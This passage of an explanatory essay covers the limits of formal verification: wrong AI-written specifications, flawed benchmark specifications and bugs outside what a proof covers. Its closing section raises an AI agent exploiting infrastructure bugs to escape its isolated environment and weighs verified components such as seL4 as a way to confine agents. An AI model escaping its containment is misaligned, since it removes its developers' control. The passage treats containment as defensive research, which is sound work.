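Proving that a program is correct requires a specification of what it should do. For some software, a standards body has already written one. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, conforms to its published standard. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes similar proofs for the cryptographic code in Windows, with specifications derived from standards. Most programs have no such standard, so the title of Mike Dodds's essay for Galois, *Specifications Don't Exist*, is only a slight exaggeration.

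An AI can write the specification too, but it may write the wrong one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example in which a program had to translate a false claim into formal mathematics. The claim was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, when the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The program's translation required x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable, and a proof checker would accept the proof.

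The same can happen with descriptions of software. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that uses a published method called Raft to keep data consistent across several computers. Claude returned what was essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. This specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the program.

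People make these mistakes too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a benchmark for verified programming. They found that 80 of its 161 problems had arguably wrong specifications, which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

A program can also fail in a part that the proof doesn't cover. A post on kirancodes.me describes tests of another version of zlib, written and verified in Lean. The tests found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. In what appears to be the same test, jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports 105 million runs with no memory errors in the verified code. The two bugs that turned up were both outside what the proof covered. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people mean many different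 things when they call a system "formally verified".

### Verified software around an unverified model

A language model runs on ordinary software, which loads its weights, multiplies matrices and passes the results to other programs. Researchers could verify all of this software without learning anything about how the model will behave. The weights are data that the software processes, so a proof that it multiplies matrices correctly holds for any weights, whether they belong to a helpful model or one trained to write malware.

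The surrounding software still matters greatly for safety. Attackers might use a bug in it to steal a model or change its weights, and an agent might use one to escape its isolated environment. In 2026, RAND, an American research institute, studied whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) put that question up for public discussion.

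There is good reason to think that formal proofs could help confine AI agents. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, expert teams spent long periods trying to break into real machines, including a manned helicopter. According to Ammann, the formally verified components held up. One of them was seL4, the core of an operating system. Its proof covers about 8,700 lines of code and took experts years. If AI can do comparable work in weeks, developers could verify much more of what confines an agent.

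Such a proof can show that an agent reaches the outside world only through channels its developers have approved, much as a safety filter limits a robot to approved actions, but it can't show that the agent uses those channels well. If the developers let an agent send email, even a perfectly verified firewall will let fraudulent messages through along with honest ones.
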